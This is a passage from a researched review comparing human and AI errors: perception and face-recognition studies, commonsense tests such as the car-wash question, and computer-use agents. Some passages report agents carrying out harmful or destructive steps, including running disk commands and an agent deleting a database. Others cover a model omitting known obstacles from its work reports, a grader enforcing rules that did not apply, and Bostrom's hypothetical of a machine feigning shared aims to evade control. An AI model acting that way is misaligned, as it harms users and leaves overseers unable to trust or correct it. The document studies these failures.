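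Newer tests fit the same pattern. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best models matched or beat people even on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) found that networks read charts more accurately than people unless the charts differed from those used in training. The networks' errors resembled one another's more than they resembled people's.

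### Faces

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested face-recognition software and found that it made both humanlike and non-human errors. Two networks, trained on the same collection of about 10 million photographs, judged whether two pictures showed the same person. At least one network was wrong on 363 of 5,460 pairs. The researchers showed volunteers these 363 pairs and 180 that both networks had got right, and used answers from 162 people. Three people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "No" to "Yes", and the average of their ratings counted as the human answer.

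The networks had wrongly matched 126 pairs of different people. The volunteers got only 4.8 percent of these pairs wrong, or about six, so nearly all the false matches were non-human errors. False matches can also lead police to the wrong person, as when US police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020.

The networks had also failed to match 237 pairs that did show the same person. People found these harder. They were wrong on about 30 percent of all the same-person pairs they saw, mostly ones the software had also missed. Even if all their mistakes had been on those pairs, people would still have been right about well over half of the software's misses.

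White volunteers were wrong on 10 percent of the pairs of White faces and 45 percent of the pairs of Black faces. Black volunteers were wrong on 4 percent of the pairs of Black faces and 55 percent of the pairs of White faces. Asian volunteers did not do best on Asian faces. The software's error rate was between 7 and 9 percent for all three groups, so it did not share most of the volunteers' weakness with faces of other races.

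The two networks' errors overlapped far more than expected by chance. One network made 231 errors and the other made 269. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found 137 errors in common, whereas unrelated errors would have overlapped in about 11 cases (κ ≈ 0.53). The shared training data probably explains some of the overlap.

The errors were also easier to predict than Schneier and Sanders's account would suggest. The researchers simulated a human review that started with the pairs for which the software's confidence was lowest or the two networks gave different answers. In the simulation, reviewing a tenth of the pairs corrected 148 errors.

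### Whether the comparisons are fair

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that people and machines can behave differently without having different abilities. A student who knows the answers may fail an exam because the print is too small. Likewise, a person and a machine may process pictures in similar ways but respond differently because one has blurrier vision, less time or fewer answers to choose from. Firestone therefore wants researchers to give machines human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each.

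People may ignore the faint alteration in an adversarial example because their eyes cannot pick it up, in which case we can't tell how they would respond if they could see it. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues designed altered pictures using networks whose input imitated the human retina, and flashed them to people for about a fifteenth of a second. People made more mistakes than on the unaltered pictures, and their mistakes tended toward the answers the researchers had intended.

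In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone restricted people in another way, by giving them only two labels to choose from for each picture. The pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a starfish or a baseball. A person would normally call such a picture a pattern, but the network did not have that option. One label was the network's and the other came from another picture, and people had to say which the machine had chosen. They were right about 74 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Some machine errors that look senseless therefore have a basis that people can see when they look for it.

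Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed those results in 2020 and ran five experiments of their own. They found much weaker agreement, which depended heavily on the pictures and on the labels people could choose from. Picking the machine's answer from two options is also easier than predicting it unprompted, and someone supervising an AI system doesn't get a short list of its possible mistakes.

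Geirhos and colleagues' experiment met some of Firestone's conditions. People saw each picture only briefly, and they and the networks used the same 16 categories. However, the networks had trained only on photographs, while the people had a lifetime's experience of drawings and silhouettes. Firestone's argument is strongest as a warning against inferring how a system works from its failures, and is less relevant to someone who has to rely on the system. For example, the owner of an emptied wallet loses the same amount even if a person with an equally poor memory would have made the same payment.

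### Reasoning

Language models learn from human writing, and they reproduce some human mistakes. Consider the argument "All mammals breathe. Whales breathe. Therefore whales are mammals." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since lizards also breathe and are not mammals. People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models did the same. Both people and models reasoned better when the logical answer agreed with everyday beliefs about the world.

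Some of these biases have faded. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among early models, larger ones gave the tempting answers more often, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided them. In 2024 Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi gave seven models tasks from psychology and found that their wrong answers were often not the ones people typically give.

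The largest direct comparison of reasoning errors is *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, from November 2026. It uses ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, each showing a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The human answers come from a collection with more than 1,700 participants. After the researchers removed apparent misclicks and trivial answers, 6,261 different wrong grids remained. Two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, attempted 400 of the puzzles ten times each. GPT-OSS-120B did so at three levels of reasoning effort.

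To identify the rule behind a wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle. They asked a language model to change a few lines, ran the changed program, and kept it if it produced the same wrong answer. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd one out red and the other shapes blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

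| Solver | Puzzles solved | Errors that a program reproduced | Of those, used the wrong feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 42.6% |

The last column covers different sets of puzzles for people and models, so only large differences mean much. People and models both tended to settle on rules that were too simple, and their most common mistake was using the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. Models that did worse, or reasoned for less time, simplified more.

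Simple classifiers given a description of the program behind each error could tell a model's error from a person's on the same puzzle 65 to 69 percent of the time. For the two model settings that solved more puzzles than people, the figure was only 57 to 63 percent, not reliably better than guessing. Some clues remained, such as an extra arithmetic step, which appeared in 10 to 16 percent of the models' errors and about 5 percent of people's.

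But people and models failed on different puzzles. The researchers compared how often each solver succeeded on each puzzle, using a correlation that is 1 if the puzzles have the same order of difficulty for two solvers and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation between people and each model setting was 0.30 to 0.34, while the correlation between pairs of model settings was 0.49 to 0.82. Half of those pairs compare two settings of the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, which makes the models look more alike than unrelated models would.

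The similarity in the form of the errors is also only partly reassuring, because the method reproduced just half of them, approximately. It looked for rules within a few edits of the right one, and a bizarre answer is the least likely to come from such a rule. The errors that no person would make may therefore be mostly among those the method did not reproduce.

### Errors that different models share

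If models make the same mistakes, a second model is a poor check on the first. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so wrong answers chosen at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across different companies and designs.

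Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure extends κ to account for which answer each model gave and the probability it assigned to that answer. More capable models made more similar errors. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

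Some of this overlap may not be specific to machines. If a question is badly written or its answer key is wrong, good models and people would both be marked wrong. Researchers would need human answers to the same questions to separate those cases from errors that only machines share.

In *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026) had five models from OpenAI and Google catalogue 87 old dissertations at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries. They report that all the models shared several habits one would not generally expect of a human cataloguer. In one record, GPT-4.1 wrote that a book had no page numbers, although the model had received only a picture of the title page. Arana-Catania and Jefferies did not measure how often human cataloguers make comparable mistakes.

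### What the measurements establish

For perception, there is good evidence that the same pictures are hard for different people and that somewhat different ones are hard for networks. This held for 16 networks in 2020 and 52 in 2021, and Klein and colleagues' statistical checks supported it. It is much less clear that the networks' wrong answers are unlike human ones. On moderately distorted pictures, models often give the same wrong label as people. In face recognition, people would have caught nearly all the systems' false matches but would also have missed many of the matches the systems missed.

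The evidence on reasoning comes mainly from one study that tested two models on abstract puzzles, and neither model was among the strongest of 2026. The study suggests that people and models often make similar kinds of errors but on different problems. It provides little evidence about mistakes over money, ownership or permission, which caused the trouble in the Lobstar Wilde and PocketOS cases.

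Even with more data, error consistency could not show whether these machine errors really differ from human ones. The measure requires items that people often get wrong, and Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for an accuracy of about 75 percent. But a non-human error, by definition, happens on a task that competent people almost always get right.

A better test would use thousands of easy everyday tasks, such as paying a bill or clearing out old files. People and several models would receive the same instructions, tools and records, and have the same gaps in memory. Judges who did not know whether a person or a model had done each task would decide whether a competent person could have made each mistake. Thousands of tasks are needed because even a model that made no absurd errors in 3,000 could still have a true rate of up to about one in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. If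 people working from Lobstar Wilde's records also gave away all the tokens, Firestone's explanation would fit, and the fault would lie in the conditions. If they almost never did, poor memory alone could not explain the transfer.

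## Whether the knowledge is missing or present but unused

If poor memory alone cannot explain why Lobstar Wilde gave away every token it had, the model behind it may have lacked an everyday fact, such as that people rarely give beggars all they own, or it may have had the fact and not used it. Developers can add the fact, but that would help only if the model lacked it.

Much of the recent research on this began with a post on the social network Mastodon. In February 2026 a user called Kévin asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

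### Opper's test

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes a test by Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through a single interface. Opper put the question to 53 models, which had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". When Opper asked each model ten more times, only 5 were right every time, and 33 were never right.

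Some models gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the wash. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeats, it made the same argument each time but concluded that the user should walk. Other models came close to the right reason but still answered incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

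Another company, Rapidata, put the same choice to about 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better. More than a quarter of people chose "walk", so it seems to be an error that humans make too. But the forced choice may have misled them, since they had two buttons, no car to wash and little reason to think, and the wording makes the question look as if it were about distance. Random clicking is unlikely to explain all the wrong answers, because half of random clicks would land on "drive", so 57 percent of people would have had to click at random. Hardly anyone who wants a clean car turns up at a car wash without it, so people are probably more likely to make this mistake on a screen than in real life.

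Opper also has a commercial interest, because Wunderlich recommends adding context to prompts as a remedy and Opper sells tools that do this. Opper published the data from every run, so outsiders can check the counts, but its evidence for the remedy comes from a different task.

In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says models have learned the answer because the question spread on Reddit. If she is right, a model can now pass this test without being any better at similar questions. Her colleague Chris Hay adds that the models that failed were typically small or had their reasoning mode switched off. Neither researcher gives figures.

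### Varying the distance

A model that answers "drive" may just favour driving in general, without taking the car into account. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing this by asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Unlike a model that just favours driving, one that takes the car into account will switch to "walk".

They first tested seven models that anyone can download, which let them read the probabilities inside the model:

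1. They asked about a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, in several wordings.
2. They did not let the model write an answer. They read off the probabilities it gave to the words "walk" and "drive" as its next word.
3. They turned these into a score, s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive), which is positive if the model prefers walking.
4. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

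If a model treated the car as indispensable, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. If it treated the need for the car as one of several considerations, the score would start lower than it does for coffee but would also fall as the distance grew.

All seven models followed the second pattern. For example, Qwen3-32B favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by about 4,400 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, the need for the car cut those odds by a factor of more than 30, to about 130 to 1. The model still preferred walking to a car wash 1 kilometre away and switched to driving only at 2 kilometres. It therefore used the fact that the car has to be there, but gave it too little weight.

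At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving, but its score fell with distance like the others. Its preference for walking had been weak, about 2.5 to 1 for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to reverse it. In Opper's test it had answered "drive" only once in ten tries, as one might expect if small changes in wording can switch it back to walking.

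Li and colleagues also varied the price of a cheap shop that could not provide the service the user needed. Five of six models chose the right shop at every price, although their scores still changed with the price. The models had no chance to reason before answering. Nobody has run the test on people, so it is unclear whether their preferences would also change with the price.

### Selectivity

The companies that sell the leading models generally do not reveal such probabilities in full, so Li and colleagues built a test for those models, CORE-100, that compares answers to pairs of questions. Each of its 100 scenarios has two versions that differ by only a few words, and a hidden constraint applies in only one of them. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, because a person can carry a lamp.

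Let a be how often a model chooses the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies, and r how often it chooses the same action when the constraint does not apply. Selectivity is the difference:

S = a − r

A model that respects the constraint exactly when it applies has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 0, since a and r are both 1.

Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators rated each version of each scenario. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios and kept only those where at least four of the five agreed on the action in each version and two others confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. Judging by the numbering, the original car-wash scenario seems to have failed, though this may only mean that one of its versions read badly. Ten models then answered every question seven times. The table shows six of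 the models.

| Respondent | Chose the action when the constraint applied (a) | Chose it when the constraint did not apply (r) | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
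| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, and the other nine models did worse. The human score is probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues chose the scenarios that these same raters agreed on.

An ordinary test contains only questions to which the constraint applies, so it measures a and ignores r. This hides the error that all ten models made more often, which was to apply a constraint that was not there. Suppose a test contained equal numbers of both versions. Its accuracy would be (a + 1 − r)/2, and an ordinary test overstates this by

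a − (a + 1 − r)/2 = (r − (1 − a))/2

For GPT-5.4 the overstatement is (0.306 − 0.084)/2 = 0.111, so its score falls from 92 percent on the ordinary questions to about 81 percent on the balanced set. The overstatement ranges from 4 to 11 points, and removing it changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the ordinary questions but fourth on selectivity.

Selectivity weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to have new tyres fitted has to go back for the car. A developer might gladly accept some needless caution from an agent that can delete files. But if a model is cautious without reason, its caution doesn't show that it can identify when caution is needed.

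Models still often missed the constraint that a thing had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. The ten models chose correctly 73 percent of the time in these scenarios, compared with 92 to nearly 100 percent for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored 47 percent. When the errand was to go across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" 46 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question of this kind right, but there were only 16 such scenarios.

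Models were also more accurate when the misleading cue was weaker. In a larger but less carefully controlled set of 500 questions, accuracy across 14 models was 70 percent when the cue was strong, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door, and 84 percent when it was weak, such as a car wash two miles away.

CORE-100 also provides some evidence about whether models lack the facts. Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the constraint without giving the answer, for instance that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Accuracy on questions with a constraint rose from 80 to 97 percent for Llama 4 Scout and from 87 to 98 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. A clause of the same length about the colour of the couch's cover made almost no difference. This shows only that the models can use a fact when someone supplies it, but a model trained on much of the internet very likely knows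 already that couches are heavy.

### Impossible tasks

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue more directly that the knowledge is present. Their test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that assume something impossible and include many figures that could prompt a calculation. In one, a worker must carry 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres in a funnel with an open bottom, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens. To pass, a model must point out the problem early in its answer and decline to do the calculation.

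The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of the requests, and eight models avoided it in fewer than 30 percent. Models did worse on requests with more numbers.

These figures do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because SaliTrap includes only requests that made a model fail. Wu and colleagues say they designed it to expose weaknesses. One of four leading models attempted each draft request. If that model passed, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better. All four leading models were also among the 12 tested. Wu and colleagues did not test any people, some of whom might make the same mistakes. For example, one request asks for the cheapest way to navigate in a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss, and many hikers might not know that a compass is useless there.

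In the most interesting failures, a model pointed out the problem and then did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 raised the problem early in about 71 percent of its answers. In 44 percent of all its answers it raised the problem and still helped, which is roughly 62 percent of the answers in which it had raised the problem. For Claude Opus 4.7, the corresponding figure was about 20 percent. Wu and colleagues report 86 percent for GLM-5.1, but their calculation leaves out the answers in which the model raised the problem and refused.

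Wu and colleagues took these failures from four models and asked the models about the central fact alone, without the sand, the prices or the schedule. The models judged it correctly 90 to 97 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge the models have.

This is surely right for the re-tested answers, but not very surprising, because the model had already mentioned the problem in each of them. The same four models did not mention the problem at all in 29 to 60 percent of their answers to the full test, and nobody asked them about those facts separately. Every statement in the follow-up also described something impossible, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored perfectly.

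### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If models have the knowledge, the right instructions might get them to use it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times for each of several prompts. With no added instructions, it never said "drive". Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. That question gives a strong hint but contains no new facts, so this is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge it needed.

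When prompted to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding, the model correctly said "drive" in 17 of 20 tries. In those 17, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the other 3 as getting the person there. When the prompt instead supplied facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home, the model said "drive" in only 6 of 20 tries.

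The fix mostly failed inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same four-part instruction into a prompt of more than 60 lines from a job-interview coaching product. On its own, the instruction had produced the right answer in 100 out of 100 tries with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside the long prompt, it produced the right answer in none of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt included an instruction to begin with specifics. In one case, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four parts, correctly stating that the car had to be there. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the conclusion cannot change it.

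Jo's experiments test only one question and include none about a gift card, so a prompt that made the model say "drive" to everything would have scored 100 percent. SaliTrap has the same weakness because all 1,145 of its requests were impossible. When Wu and colleagues told GLM-5.1 to check first whether a task was physically possible, the share of traps it avoided rose from 26 to 57 percent, but the test could not show whether the model had also begun to refuse reasonable requests.

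Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three instructions on both versions of their questions. They asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly increased selectivity, by 0.04.

On the earlier set of 500 questions, the instruction to list conditions seemed to help. The share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 66 to 75 percent. On CORE-100, however, the same instruction made GPT-5.4 apply absent constraints slightly more often, and its selectivity fell by 0.04. Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the 500 questions also rose, but its score on the questions with a constraint, which the instruction was meant to improve, fell from 67 to 57 percent.

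A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether the answer would still work. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 answered as if an absent constraint applied about 43 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

These results do not refute Jo's, because Li and colleagues did not test the instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models they tested already respected real constraints at least 87 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Jo's four-part instruction may help a model that often misses constraints. But recommending it as a general fix would require knowing how it affects answers to questions that have no hidden constraint.

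Automatic graders make a similar mistake. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which constraint a scenario was about and asked it to grade answers. When the constraint did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question and the correct answer. A model that checks an agent's actions against a list of rules might also enforce rules that do not apply.

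### Familiar riddles with changed facts

The car-wash question misleads models because it looks like an ordinary question about distance. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which an ordinary question looks like a riddle. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. The researchers changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the question no longer needs a trick answer, and made similar changes to 29 other riddles.

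Nine models answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. One hundred people at Princeton University answered 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones correctly. Nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from finding a trick where there was none.

Memorization seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they could recite, but also more likely to get altered versions of those riddles wrong. This is hard to explain as missing knowledge, since the models can presumably count from Friday to Monday.

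The comparison with people is less fair on the real riddles, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but kept those from models that could recite it. People also got one in five of the altered riddles wrong, and the closing question, "How is that possible?", leads everyone to look for a trick. None of the models used a reasoning mode, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 91 percent correct across both kinds, much better than the rest, so even among models that answer at once, not all are prone to the error.

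### Agents that carry on regardless

A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash does little harm, but an agent acts on its mistakes. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. They wrote 90 tasks in which a sensible assistant would stop, ask or look more closely. The problem took one of several forms:

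- The instructions sound harmless but the contents are not. An agent has to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat.
- The instructions leave something out. An agent has to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and one deletes everything.
- The instructions contradict themselves or ask for the impossible. An agent has to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them, or set aside 20,000 gigabytes of disk space that the computer does not have.

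On average, the nine models set out to do the harmful or senseless thing in 80.8 percent of the tasks and completed it in 41.3 percent. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often, in 63.3 percent of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5 percent. When an agent could not create the 20,000 gigabytes through the ordinary menus, it sometimes tried low-level disk commands, some of which left the virtual computer unable to start.

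Some agents wrote down the correct reasoning and then did something else. Others justified a harmful step by pointing out that the user had asked for it. This resembles the PocketOS case, but that agent listed the safety rules it had broken only after deleting the database, whereas these agents sometimes gave the relevant reasoning before they acted. Telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before each step, reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

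Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the 80.8 percent, like the SaliTrap scores, is weak evidence about everyday use. The models date from 2025 or earlier. No one gave the tasks to people. Few people would post a death threat when told to copy a file, but many computer users do not know what the numerical code for full access means and might also follow that instruction.

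### What this means for building knowledge in and for learning it

These results weaken the case for giving language models more facts like those in Cyc. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the location of the car in its prompt and still recommended walking most of the time. This fits Bar-Hillel's doubt that a machine could pick out the few relevant facts, a task the qualification problem makes harder.

In a program like McCarthy's Advice Taker, a formal rule could state that washing a car at a car wash requires the car to be there. The program would then give the same answer at every distance, which is the flat line that Li and colleagues looked for and did not find. This advantage supports Lenat and Marcus's proposal to check a model's answers with a logical program more than their proposal to train models on millions of obvious truths. But the check would work only if it could tell when each rule applies,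 and GPT-5.4 failed to do that as a grader.

Advocates of learning can fairly say that models acquired most of these facts as they predicted, without anyone writing them down. DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity also suggests that training can teach a model when a constraint matters, at least on short written questions. But more text of the same kind may not be enough, because the better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it did when the facts changed. The view that machines generalise from the wrong features would predict this, since the familiar wording is a shortcut that nearly always works.

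Pairs of questions like those in CORE-100 might be useful for training as well as testing. When two questions differ by only one word but have different right answers, a model cannot answer both correctly by relying on the distance or the general wording. None of these studies trained a model this way, and training KataGo against one attack did not protect it from slightly different ones.

The studies did not include paired tests on agents either. In such a test, an agent could be given the same wallet twice, once with a request to close the account and move all the money to the owner's new account, and once with a request to send a small gift. An agent that sent everything both times would repeat the Lobstar Wilde error. An agent that refused both requests would pass an ordinary safety test, but its owner could not use it to close an account.

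## Whether absurd errors disappear as systems become more capable

An agent that empties a wallet when asked for a small gift has misunderstood its owner, and one might expect a more intelligent agent to understand better. The psychologist Steven Pinker based an argument on this expectation in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract in Popular Science, describes imagined cases in which a very powerful AI pursues a harmless goal with disastrous results. It floods a town when told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, or turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips when told to make them.

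Pinker calls these scenarios self-refuting because they require a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter but so foolish that it causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. He also thinks people clever enough to build such a machine would test it before giving it control of the world.

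### Understanding and wanting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already answered a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, programmers give a machine the goal of making people happy, and it plans to put electrodes in everyone's brain. The machine may understand that the programmers did not mean this, but its goal is happiness as they defined it in the code, not what they meant. It might even use its knowledge of what they meant to pretend to share their aims until they could no longer stop it.

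The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, whoever set the goal left out something people care about. The machine may predict those problems, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid them.

Pinker argues that an intelligent machine need not want power, because being smart is not the same as wanting something. For the same reason, the machine need not want what its owner wants. His remark about conflicting goals has the same weakness, because an intelligent machine will be good at balancing the water level against the townspeople's interests only if it cares about both.

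The public exchange that followed did little to settle this. *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accused Pinker's chapter of misquoting sources and ignoring contrary evidence. After the writer Phil Torres criticised the book in Salon, Pinker replied in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker opened the email by saying that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning about AI. Whether or not that is true, it has no bearing on whether a machine could understand people and ignore them.

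The two sides are mostly discussing different errors. Pinker gives a reason to expect fewer blunders caused by misunderstanding as machines improve. Bostrom and Russell discuss machines that competently pursue an unwanted goal, and greater intelligence would make such machines more dangerous. Neither side says much about a system that understands its task and tries to do it, but occasionally makes a mistake.

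The superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat also shows that a system can combine great skill with elementary blunders. Pinker could reply that the program is skilled at only one thing. ChatGPT was much broader, and in *Will ChatGPT supplant us writers, thinkers* Pinker noted that it wrote plausible prose while making "elementary errors of common sense". It also stated falsehoods with confidence, such as that the United States had had four female presidents. But ChatGPT was nowhere near able to outwit humanity, so it does not refute him either. Finding out what happens to such blunders as models improve requires measurement.

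### Easy questions and confident answers

The best-known evidence that absurd errors persist as systems become more capable is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), though it is now mainly of historical interest. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama, on tasks such as adding numbers, solving anagrams and answering questions about geography and science. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (the model declined to answer or did not address the question). They also asked people to judge how hard each question was.

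Larger models that had received more training from human feedback gave more correct answers. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But much of the improvement came on harder questions, and the models still made some errors on easy ones, so they couldn't be trusted completely at any level of difficulty.

The newer models also declined to answer much less often. Suppose an old model answers 40 questions in 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 40, while a new model answers 60 correctly, gets 35 wrong and declines 5. Accuracy has risen by half, but the user receives 35 wrong answers instead of 20. Zhou and colleagues found that people often failed to notice when an answer was wrong. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that supervision by users will not solve the problem.

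The models in the main study were already dated when it was published, so Zhou and colleagues also published dozens of examples of similar failures by models from later in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the failures still happened, but not how often, because the researchers selected conversations in which something had gone wrong.

Models have improved greatly since then, and the best now score about as well as people on written puzzles about everyday life. They also make fewer errors on OpenAI's internal benchmark of prompts that tend to induce them. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the error rate at low reasoning effort fell from 53.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra. At maximum effort it fell from 22.3 to 4.3 percent, so the newer model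 made fewer errors at low effort than the older one did at maximum effort.

This large improvement is evidence that such errors can become less common. But OpenAI reported the results itself, using prompts it had chosen for being difficult in this way. Some of those prompts might also mislead people, so the remaining errors may not be absurd. An error rate of 4.3 percent also means that the system still failed on about one in 23 prompts.

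The trend towards giving an answer instead of admitting a difficulty has not clearly reversed. GPT-6.1 Terra was more likely than its predecessor to report its limitations honestly. But the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Such omissions make an agent's errors harder for others to catch.

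### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that gets something wrong every time has a different problem from one that usually gets it right. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. That figure could describe either problem. The model might always get 62.5 percent of the questions right and the rest wrong, or it might have a 91 percent chance of success on every attempt at every question, since 0.91⁵ is also about 0.625. The truth is probably somewhere between the two.

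Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They asked each model every question at least 30 times in most of the experiments, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

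Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

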